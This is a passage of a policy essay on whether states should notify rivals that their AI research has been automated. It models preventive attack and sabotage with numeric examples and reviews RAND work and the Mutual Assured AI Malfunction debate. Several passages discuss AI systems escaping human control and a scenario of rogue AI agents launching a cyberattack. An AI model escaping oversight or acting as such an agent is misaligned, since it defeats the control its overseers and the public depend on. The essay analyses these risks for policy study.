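Hacking is probably the quickest way to turn a research lead into power over a rival, because software doesn't need factories. So a state could alarm its rival with a powerful enough cyber model before automating its AI research. A model that could disable the rival's radar, communications and power grid would already give the state the advantage that automated research might later bring.

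OpenAI reported a crossing of this general kind on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The announcement came from a company and addressed the public, but officials in Beijing could read it too, so it had much the same effect as a capability notice. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI emergencies.

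This is only one case, and a model can meet OpenAI's definition without being able to disable a country's air defences. The Chinese government may also have doubted the claim or assumed that its own companies would soon catch up. But the announcement at least shows that a developer can disclose a frightening capability without ending cooperation between its government and a rival.

Cyber capability could shift power faster than automated research, but the sizes of the two shifts are harder to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues class a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear, since the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a model that could blind early-warning systems or block launch orders would threaten the nuclear deterrent itself. A rival that suspected another state had such a model would have more to fear from it in the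 next week than from an automated laboratory.

It might still have less reason to attack the developer. Once a cyber model exists, its owner can copy it onto military computers in many places. Destroying the laboratory would leave the weapon intact and might provoke its owner into using it. The rival would usually do better to disconnect vital systems, fix flaws and put its forces on alert. (If it believed that a disabling cyberattack was imminent, it might strike first, but that would be a preemptive attack.)

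The advantages of automated AI research, by contrast, lie mostly in the future and depend on data centres that keep running. In the example of the six-month lead, an outage that stopped the leader's research for the first six months would let the follower catch up. A notice could also help the rival choose a target, even if it gave no location. There are only a few frontier laboratories, and the rival may already know where their large data centres are but not which company's work is most urgent to stop. Backup sites would limit the damage, and if the leader had already copied its best models elsewhere, the attack would delay further progress but leave the leader's existing gains intact.

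Premise 2 is therefore too broad. A cyber crossing that endangered nuclear forces could alarm a rival more than automated AI research would, and sooner. But automated research gives a stronger reason for a preventive attack, because more of the shift in power is still to come and the rival has a better chance of stopping it. The argument for silence is much weaker for biological weapons and self-replication, so states could agree to exchange notices about those even if they refused to report automated research.

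### The danger that both states share

Automated AI research would endanger the state that announces it as well as its rival. Chan and colleagues warn that people may have little or no oversight of the research, which raises the risk that superintelligent systems permanently escape human control. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let the automated research run at full speed with today's safeguards. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

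A state that worries about controlling its own automated AI research has a reason to tell its rival about it, because it should also worry about a rival that is a few months behind and may be less careful. Sharing what it has learned could help the rival avoid the same mistakes. It could also ask the rival to watch for escaped copies and to send its own notice when the rival automates its AI research.

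But the rival now has a second reason to attack. Even if the sender could prove that it would never use its AI systems for conquest, the rival might expect it to lose control of them by accident. The rival also couldn't count on the sender to be cautious, since Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

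The shared danger also gives the rival a reason to attack before the system escapes, because bombing the data centre afterwards wouldn't undo the escape. But an early attack might make an escape more likely if the leader responded by moving its research to a hidden site and skipping safety tests to make up for lost time.

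## Why a state might attack before a rival grows stronger

A rival that fears being left behind could make a deal instead of attacking. Because an attack harms both sides, some deal should leave each of them better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight anyway. One reason is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its strength later, so a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails.

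A capability notice could reduce misjudgment but worsen the commitment problem. If a rival has overestimated a state's progress in AI, learning the truth might calm it. But the commitment problem could lead two governments to fight even if each knew exactly how strong the other was and would become.

### How a bargain fails

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100 to each. They are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side. If they split the prize evenly instead, each gets 50.

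Now one of them automates its AI research, and both expect that it will soon have a 90% chance of winning. After the shift, a war would be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to the rising state, so it won't settle for less, and the declining state can get at most 20 by bargaining. The declining state can get 40 by fighting today, so it fights, and the rising state also ends up with 40. Both would have preferred a binding agreement to split the prize evenly. The rising state may sincerely promise to honor that split, but it will soon be able to demand 80, and no court can hold it to its promise.

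In this simple version, the declining state fights if the shift is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the shift is 40 points and the combined losses are 20. If each side instead lost 25 points by fighting, war now would be worth only 25 to the declining state. A later deal could give it up to 35 (100 − (90 − 25)), so peace would be possible.

The rising state could also compensate its rival in advance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why this may not be enough when the shift is large and fast. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and the shift comes at the end of the first year. Even if the rising state gives its rival all 10 from the first year, it can then expect 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 from a war over the remaining 90. Its rival can therefore get at most 19 from the later years, for a total of 29, which is less than the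 40 it can get by fighting now.

If the same shift took six years, the two states could share the proceeds in the meantime, and only 40 would be left to fight over. A war just before the shift would be worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 to the declining state, while a deal afterward could give it up to 14. So if automated AI research took years to produce military power, the leader would have time to persuade its rival not to attack, perhaps by offering chips or access to its AI models. It would have much less to offer if the balance changed within months.

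### The probability at which sabotage pays

The declining state in this example knows that the shift is coming. A real rival would have to guess whether the crossing had happened, but it would also have options that would hurt it less than war. Suppose it is considering sabotage, which succeeds with probability *s* and means a loss of *K* whether or not it works. Success saves the rival from a loss of *L* if the crossing has happened, but if it hasn't, the rival loses *K* for nothing.

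A rival that puts the probability of a crossing at *p* expects sabotage to reduce its losses by *p* × *s* × *L*. Sabotage is worthwhile when this is more than *K*, so the attack threshold is *p* = *K*/(*sL*). With *K* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and *L* = 80, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 80) = 25%. A rival would then attack if it thought a crossing 30% likely, but not if it thought one 20% likely.

If the victim retaliates with probability *r*, and retaliation costs the rival *R*, the rival has to add *rR* to the cost of the sabotage. A 30% chance of retaliation costing 50 adds 15, which raises the threshold from 10/40 = 25% to 25/40 = 62.5%.

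Sabotage might also delay the project rather than stop it. If the delay averts a fraction *d* of the loss, the threshold becomes (*K* + *rR*)/(*sdL*). If success averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles from 25% to 50%.

| Situation | Change from the first case | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First case | *K* = 10, *s* = 0.5, *L* = 80 | 25% |
| The victim may retaliate | *rR* adds 15 to the cost | 62.5% |
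| Success only delays the project | *d* = 0.5 | 50% |
| Retaliation and delay together | *rR* adds 15, and *d* = 0.5 | 125%, so no attack |
| The project could be at any of four sites, and the rival can hit one | *s* falls to 0.125 | 100% |
| Cheap, covert sabotage that rarely works | *K* = 1, *s* = 0.1 | 12.5% |

These numbers are invented and no government will decide by formula, but they illustrate when a notice would make a difference. In the earlier example, silence leaves the rival at 40% confidence and a notice raises it to 95%. The rival would already attempt low-risk sabotage at 40%. If it expected an attack to provoke retaliation and gain only a delay, it wouldn't attack even at 95%. The notice triggers an attack only in the cases with thresholds of 62.5% and 50%, where silence would have prevented it. The argument for silence therefore concerns actions that the rival would take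 if it were nearly certain, but not on suspicion alone.

In the row with four sites, a notice that named the site would help the rival choose a target, and the threshold would fall from 100% back to 25%. The five premises of the argument for silence do not cover this, because they concern only how confident the rival is that the crossing has happened. A government could reduce this particular danger by leaving the location out of its notice.

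*L* also depends on what the rival could do instead of attacking. A rival that expects to steal the leader's research within months, or to make the same discoveries itself, has less to lose by waiting. If these alternatives reduced *L* from 80 to 20, the threshold in the first case would rise from 25% to 100%.

### Four variables and a low probability of war

RAND's work on preventive attack addresses much the same questions without algebra, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of variables that affect the risk. Import AI quotes four of them from the later RAND report.

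The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power, which affects *L*. If advanced AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states may feel they have time to catch up. If self-improving AI systems can change the military balance very quickly, the pressure to attack is greater, which agrees with Powell's point about fast shifts.

The second variable is how well an attack would work, represented by *s* and *d*. If AGI requires enormous data centres, a few of them could become critical targets. The RAND report suggests dispersing and hardening data centres and building in redundancy, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

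The third factor is the harm a state risks by attacking, mostly through escalation. A state gains nothing by preventing its future defeat if the attack starts a general war that destroys it now. Leaders who thought they could avoid that war, and who believed that AGI would otherwise leave them at the mercy of their enemies, "might roll the iron dice", in the report's words.

The last variable is how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including one in which the stronger rival only makes excessive demands. The commitment problem is dangerous when the declining state expects the rival to exploit its strength. An American lead in AI would also leave Canada relatively weaker, but nobody expects Canada to attack American data centres in response.

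Belief in explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for the first mover raises the odds of an attack more than the other considerations do. Even so, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This seems reasonable, since a leader would have to expect a disastrous shift in power, an effective attack and limited retaliation before going to war. But the conclusion is about war, and a state might well expect an attack with malicious code to fall short of that.

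The report also finds that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. The first state to automate AI research might therefore be the likelier attacker once a second state approaches the same point, because its new capabilities could lower its threshold for attacking by making an attack easier and more effective. In that case, the second state would have more reason to fear sending a notice, whereas the argument for silence is based on the risk that a lagging state attacks the first.

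Suppose the United States automates its AI research, China does the same six months later, and each notifies the other. China would learn from the American notice that it had fallen behind. The United States would learn from the Chinese notice that its lead was about to shrink, at a time when it might have much better cyberweapons than before. A mutual duty to notify could therefore put the second state to automate at greater risk of attack than the first, even though the first state's notice is more dramatic news.

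### Nuclear retaliation

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to produce the sort of shift in power that his theory identifies as dangerous. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

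Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. A large lead in AI would help a state much less in a nuclear crisis than in a conventional war.

A state with AGI could escape this situation only by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time, using thousands of components that nobody could test together beforehand. If the operation had 1,000 steps and each independently worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The enemy could use decoys to make the task even harder.

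A perfect missile defence might not help either, since an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or hide them on the seabed. Fearon accepts that AI-assisted hacking could disable a state's nuclear command systems for a time, but thinks isolating those systems from outside networks would do a lot to protect them.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive attack. The declining state's own arsenal protects it from conquest, so it has less to fear from the rising state, whose arsenal also makes attacking more dangerous. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1% chance that its sabotage will end in nuclear war, and counts such a war as a loss of 3,000. This adds 30 to its expected loss from attacking and raises the threshold in the first case from 25% to 100%.

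That calculation applies better to a missile strike on a data centre than to hidden interference with a training run. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter on averting such attacks in Kreps and colleagues, thinks some attacks would certainly be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. Nobody can say in advance exactly where that limit lies, so a saboteur could misjudge it.

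Fearon also accepts that a rival would have some things to fear. The first state to exploit AGI might seize territory that isn't vital to a nuclear opponent, and better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His chapter therefore offers little reassurance to a rival that wants to stop an automated laboratory because its owner might lose control of it, since a nuclear arsenal that deters governments may not deter an escaped AI system.

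### Leaders who may not believe the forecasts

A rival's leaders could believe that AGI will defeat nuclear deterrence even if Fearon is right that it won't. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on what it can really do or when it arrives. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

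Doubt about how far AI will advance can also make a preventive attack less likely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A leader who shares this scepticism might accept that an American laboratory has automated its research and still not expect a great loss. In the formula, a notice would raise *p* while *L* stayed small. But the notice might also weaken the leader's scepticism, because it would be evidence that language models can do more than the leader thought.

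Even leaders who expect AGI to matter a great deal may prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can of their research, and try to put the technology to better use. Preventive attacks would interfere with this plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI built by a private American company. In either case, a capability notice from Washington might lead Beijing to increase its spying without resorting to sabotage.

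RAND's exercises provide some evidence of how differently officials could react to the same news. Predd and colleagues ran one of them, Two Moonshots, six times, and participants had to advise the American president. Exercises in this series last two hours. RAND selects 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

In the first round of Two Moonshots, participants learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company asked the government for support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. Participants never had to react to official notice from a rival that it had crossed such a threshold.

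Participants argued about whether to believe the technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Their views on this shaped how aggressively they wanted to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

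The exercise only weakly supports the RAND report's emphasis on beliefs. Its participants were advising an American president, so it can't show how Chinese leaders would react if the United States automated its AI research. The same facts led some participants towards confrontation and others towards cooperation. This is probably the more useful result, because the argument for silence assumes that notifying a rival pushes it in only one direction.

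### Ways to raise a rival's threshold

A state that has automated its AI research could also try to make an attack less attractive, whether or not it notifies its rivals. Mueller groups the ways to do this into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of a rival's calculation.

The state could protect its project by hardening or concealing its data centres, or by building spares. These measures lower *s*, but they are expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, such as the power supply, the chip factories or the researchers. Mueller also warns that a low chance of success won't deter an attacker that would lose almost nothing by trying, as in the last row of the table.

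A second approach is to threaten retaliation, which raises *rR*. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker AI industry to destroy the leader's stronger one. The threat is also less effective if the attacker expects to stay hidden.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which the United States suffers a massive cyberattack and only later learns that rogue AI agents caused it. Across four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI system or someone else. After a capability notice, a much smaller event could cause similar confusion. If a data centre failed a week after its government had told Beijing about the automated research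 inside, officials would probably suspect sabotage, even if the real cause was a faulty cooling system.

The third approach is to reassure the rival or reward it for holding back, which lowers *L*. The leader could offer joint research or access to its technology, or deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack. The commitment problem applies here too, because the leader can withdraw these offers once it is stronger. Mueller proposes making the benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, and designing agreements that give each side as little reason as possible to break them.

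Shared dangers may make cooperation more attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AGI race as a series of games between states. In a version of the model with risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that don't do what people intend, those risks can create conditions for states to cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

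The three approaches can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make the rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Mueller thinks better ways of identifying covert attackers are worth having in any case, and that most measures to make AI infrastructure more resilient don't threaten anyone.

A state that fears its rival's AI can take precautions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Resilience would make an attack on American AI less likely to succeed. The defences would reduce what the United States would lose if China crossed the threshold, and so weaken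 its reason to attack China.

Mueller also advises a state that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival feels insecure. A government could follow this advice in a capability notice by reporting that AI research had been automated, without predicting what would come next. But he points out that the American government has little say in how AGI is portrayed compared with companies and individuals who have strong reasons to promote it to investors. Officials in Beijing would read a cautious American notice alongside public statements by the laboratory's chief executive.

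## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance

Mueller wants to make sabotage less attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), instead want AI projects to stay easy to sabotage, because they expect the threat to stop any state from trying to dominate the others. Their advice gives reasons both for and against capability notices, since they single out automated AI research as the activity most likely to provoke sabotage but also urge states to be open about their AI projects.

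### Why rivals would not accept a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state races towards superintelligence, its rivals will try to disable the project before it succeeds, because their survival is at risk whether or not the state keeps control of the resulting system. A state that kept control could overwhelm them as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the doctrine's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises wouldn't help. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends wouldn't reassure Russia, which is another instance of the commitment problem. They also think fully automated AI research would gravely worry a country's allies, because an escaped system would threaten them too. Canada might have little fear of American conquest and still want an American laboratory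 to stop such research.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think it needs no treaty. They argue that large AI projects are already easy to spy on and disrupt, so a state that recognises this will expect sabotage if it bids for a monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that it's unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both, since Hendrycks and Khoja predict that capable states will threaten dangerous projects whatever anyone advises, and recommend escalation ladders, red lines and inspections to make the process less haphazard. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendations would make matters worse.

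The doctrine's term for fully autonomous AI research and development is "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, so a company whose AI systems lead 26% of the work isn't running an intelligence recursion.

A recursion risks both a rapidly growing lead and a loss of control. A defender of the doctrine, replying below Wildeford and Delaney's article, says rivals should care about the gap in capability between states rather than how capable any one state's AI is. The doctrine treats a recursion as a bid for dominance because it could widen that gap so quickly.

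Hendrycks and Khoja write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. That is a fair description of the laboratory in the opening case.

### From espionage to open hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities, possibly against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

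The escalation ladder is supposed to give the target chances to change course. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threatening state to start with milder steps, using them to signal its growing discomfort and its willingness to go further. Barnett and Scher, who are much less confident that deterrence would be stable, suggest avoiding large jumps in severity, telling the other side which violations will lead to escalation, and offering clear ways to de-escalate.

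A capability notice could upset this sequence. The rival would learn from a single message what might otherwise have taken months of spying, during which it could have protested or taken mild action. If it believed that the recursion was well advanced, it might skip the milder responses because they would take too long. A notice sent early in the process would be less dangerous in this respect than one sent half a year later.

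### Inspections, and the reward for hiding

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spies alone to decide whether a project warrants sabotage. The inspected state is supposed to benefit too, because accepting inspections would lower its risk of being sabotaged.

AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An AI verifier would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was complying with agreed limits. The proposal is speculative, as its authors admit. Because the verifier would reveal less than a human inspector, it could ease the arms control problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. But it wouldn't protect a state that was breaking the limits, since even a one-word report would reveal the violation.

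People who argue for silence see the same threat as a reason for a state to hide its project. They assume that a recursion is already under way, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have in mind projects that turn out to be acceptable.

How much the rival already suspects also matters. Suppose it will sabotage a data centre if it thinks the chance of a recursion inside is above 50%, and that an inspection would settle whether there is one.

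| Rival's suspicion before the inspection | Data centre runs a chatbot | Data centre runs a recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Inspection prevents an attack | Rival attacks with or without an inspection |
| 20% | No attack with or without an inspection | Inspection provokes an attack |

Of these four cases, openness helps in the top left, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, and does harm in the bottom right, as the argument for silence holds. Neither position therefore refutes the other.

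Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that hiding is also dangerous. If a state hardened its project against attack and dismissed demands for transparency, they say, its rivals could see this as ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent. In the table, a refusal could raise the rival's suspicion from 20% to above 50%. This is a good reply when the rival has already asked for an inspection, but a government that hasn't been asked can stay silent without refusing anything.

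MAIM leaves room for one kind of recursion. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues envisage that states might eventually undertake a slow recursion supervised by several countries, so they object specifically to a fast recursion by one state alone. The supervised version would require openness, because the other countries couldn't supervise research they didn't know about. The government in the opening case is badly placed to benefit from this exception, since its AI systems already run the laboratory and it has consulted nobody.

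Several writers have noted that threats may encourage secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and deliberately make it difficult for an enemy to judge their progress. This is close to the argument for silence about automated research, though it applies to AI development in general. They call the strategy risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination about red lines and escalation.

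In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND Corporation project, Mazarr favours a strategy of restraint and resilience. He asked ChatGPT to summarise it and endorses the result, which lists secrecy first among the dangers that threats of disruption could amplify. Barnett and Scher think early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical for mutual threats to work at all. For instance, states could start tracking all AI chips now, or agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

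Barnett and Scher also point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Companies are unlikely to want security weak enough to let Chinese intelligence in.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find none clearly present in MAIM.

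| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Does MAIM have it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? |
|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of a weapon | No, because AI improves gradually |
| An attack that the victim can see coming | No, because states may hide projects, and even visible ones are hard to assess |
| Certainty about who attacked | No, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
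| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation that is very likely to succeed | Unclear, because the victim can rebuild data centres or train models elsewhere |
| Weapons that rarely escape their owners' control | Unclear, because AI systems might |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons between MAIM and nuclear deterrence unhelpful. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack afterwards, whereas MAIM works by threatening to disable a project before it succeeds. To make that threat, a state doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would be able to identify the saboteur.

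Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) are right that it doesn't need everything that nuclear deterrence needs, but they dismiss the need for attribution too quickly. They also want early, limited sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails mysteriously, the laboratory might blame a software bug and carry on. It can't understand the warning unless it knows that someone caused the failure, and who.

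Mazarr objects to the comparison for a different reason. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. In his view, MAIM would reverse this by making the threat to strike first a permanent part of the relationship.

Barnett and Scher, drawing partly on *Refining MAIM* (2025) by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that deterrence requires a red line that rivals can monitor and that both sides know about. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must also be large enough, and the target must respond to it as expected.

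### Whether there is a clear red line

Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that because the critical moment would be so hard to recognise, each side would scrutinise the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, and either could easily attack by mistake.

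Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the doctrine's red line is the recursion. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but they don't think a line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly where that threshold lies. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

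The example of the power grid is of limited help because everyone would know that the grid had gone down, and the only uncertainty is how much damage would provoke a nuclear response, whereas a rival might not know whether a recursion had happened at all. The definition of a recursion is also as open to dispute as the companies' own thresholds, since a laboratory could keep a dozen people to approve experiments and call its research merely AI-assisted.

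Even a clear red line is useless if a state that crosses it can become too strong to stop before rivals can respond. Barnett and Scher define "breakout time" as the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond permitted levels, and say that rivals must be able to detect and respond to the danger within that time. They warn that breakout times may be very short once AI systems can automate AI research, even for a state with limited computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's view that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that if the path is shorter, states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider safety margin.

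If the breakout time is eight months, a rival that needs six months to discover the recursion and three to prepare its sabotage will be ready a month too late. If it receives a capability notice on the first day, it will be ready with five months to spare. A notice would therefore fix two weaknesses in MAIM. The rival would learn of the crossing in time, and a blurred process would become a definite event. This is a serious drawback for the sender, because the notice would make its rival's threat more workable.

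### Whether a rival could disrupt the project

The case that states can sabotage AI projects is fairly strong for now. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an underground data centre would take several times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to spies, insiders and hackers.

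Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That matters if the aim is to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but MAIM would require stopping only one project. An attacker that knew which data centres the project used might have far fewer targets. The owner could then move the work to other data centres, though, so a single attack might not be enough.

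Repeated attacks would be harder. Barnett and Scher suggest that defenders might learn from each attack until no usable sabotage methods were left. They also note that disrupting a huge training run is much easier than stopping a small amount of further training on an existing model. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects learned to resist digital sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would become unstable.

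The defender quoted earlier concludes that states should keep themselves vulnerable to sabotage, for example by agreeing to keep their computing power centralised even when they no longer need to. This would keep the threat effective, but a state with automated AI research would be giving up its best protection when it had the most to lose.

### Whether it would dare to

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would carry out the threat. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, but MAIM requires them to treat the training as something close to an act of war. Leaders would also need to be very confident that superintelligence would let a rival dominate them before they risked a war to stop it.

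Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials learn what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the pursuit of dominance better than efforts to prevent it. They also say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little justification to spy on rival AI projects or prepare attacks on them, since that is their job.

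This is more convincing for the lower rungs of the ladder than for the higher ones. Agencies may prepare an attack routinely, but a head of government would probably have to approve one that a nuclear power might treat as war. The precedents that Barnett and Scher mention are consistent with this. They are cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme by the United States and Israel, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Neither Iran nor North Korea could have hurt the United States as badly as China or Russia could. Barnett and Scher also observe that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

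A rival considering an attack on the United States must also consider the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy review, which declared that the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat deters rivals from attacking American infrastructure, it may also deter them from attacking American data centres, in which case MAIM would fail.

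The published debate about MAIM is mostly American, which makes it hard to tell how Beijing would see the doctrine. IAPS puts China's expectations first among the claims the doctrine depends on, because China would take the risks of sabotage only if it expected something close to total disempowerment. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, rather than an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. His summary is secondhand, but it is at least based on reports about China, and it suggests that Beijing might at first be slower to attack than the doctrine predicts.

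### Whether the threat would change the target's behaviour

A state could believe the threat and race anyway. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or rivals sabotage it. The threat therefore gives the state little more to lose by trying.

Suppose a state values success at 100 and must spend 10 on the attempt. If the only alternative is to stop and get nothing, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%. Sabotage would have to work at least 90% of the time to deter the state.

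Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is to aim the heaviest threats at especially risky methods, above all the recursion, so the state could choose safer research and keep its AI industry. Suppose this slower route is worth 30 to the state and nobody would sabotage it. If *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, which is more than 30 only when *q* is below 60%. Sabotage that succeeds two times in three would now be enough to deter the state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research.

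Mazarr argues that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked, because it could then prevent the attack. A state close to success would therefore have an incentive to hurry and keep quiet. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington might mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff.

If a state crosses the line, its rival has to decide whether to carry out its threat. A rival that only suspects a recursion can put off the decision by asking its spies for better evidence. A capability notice would take away that excuse. If Beijing had publicly named a recursion as its red line and then did nothing after Washington announced one, its later threats would be less believable. Some leaders might attack mainly to keep their threats believable, even if they were unsure how much the recursion would achieve.

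### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the doctrine would reduce these dangers by giving states ways to communicate and inspect. This reply works if states adopt those measures along with the threats. But threats are easier to make and don't need a rival's consent, and a state that adopted only the threats would face the dangers without the communication and inspection meant to reduce them.

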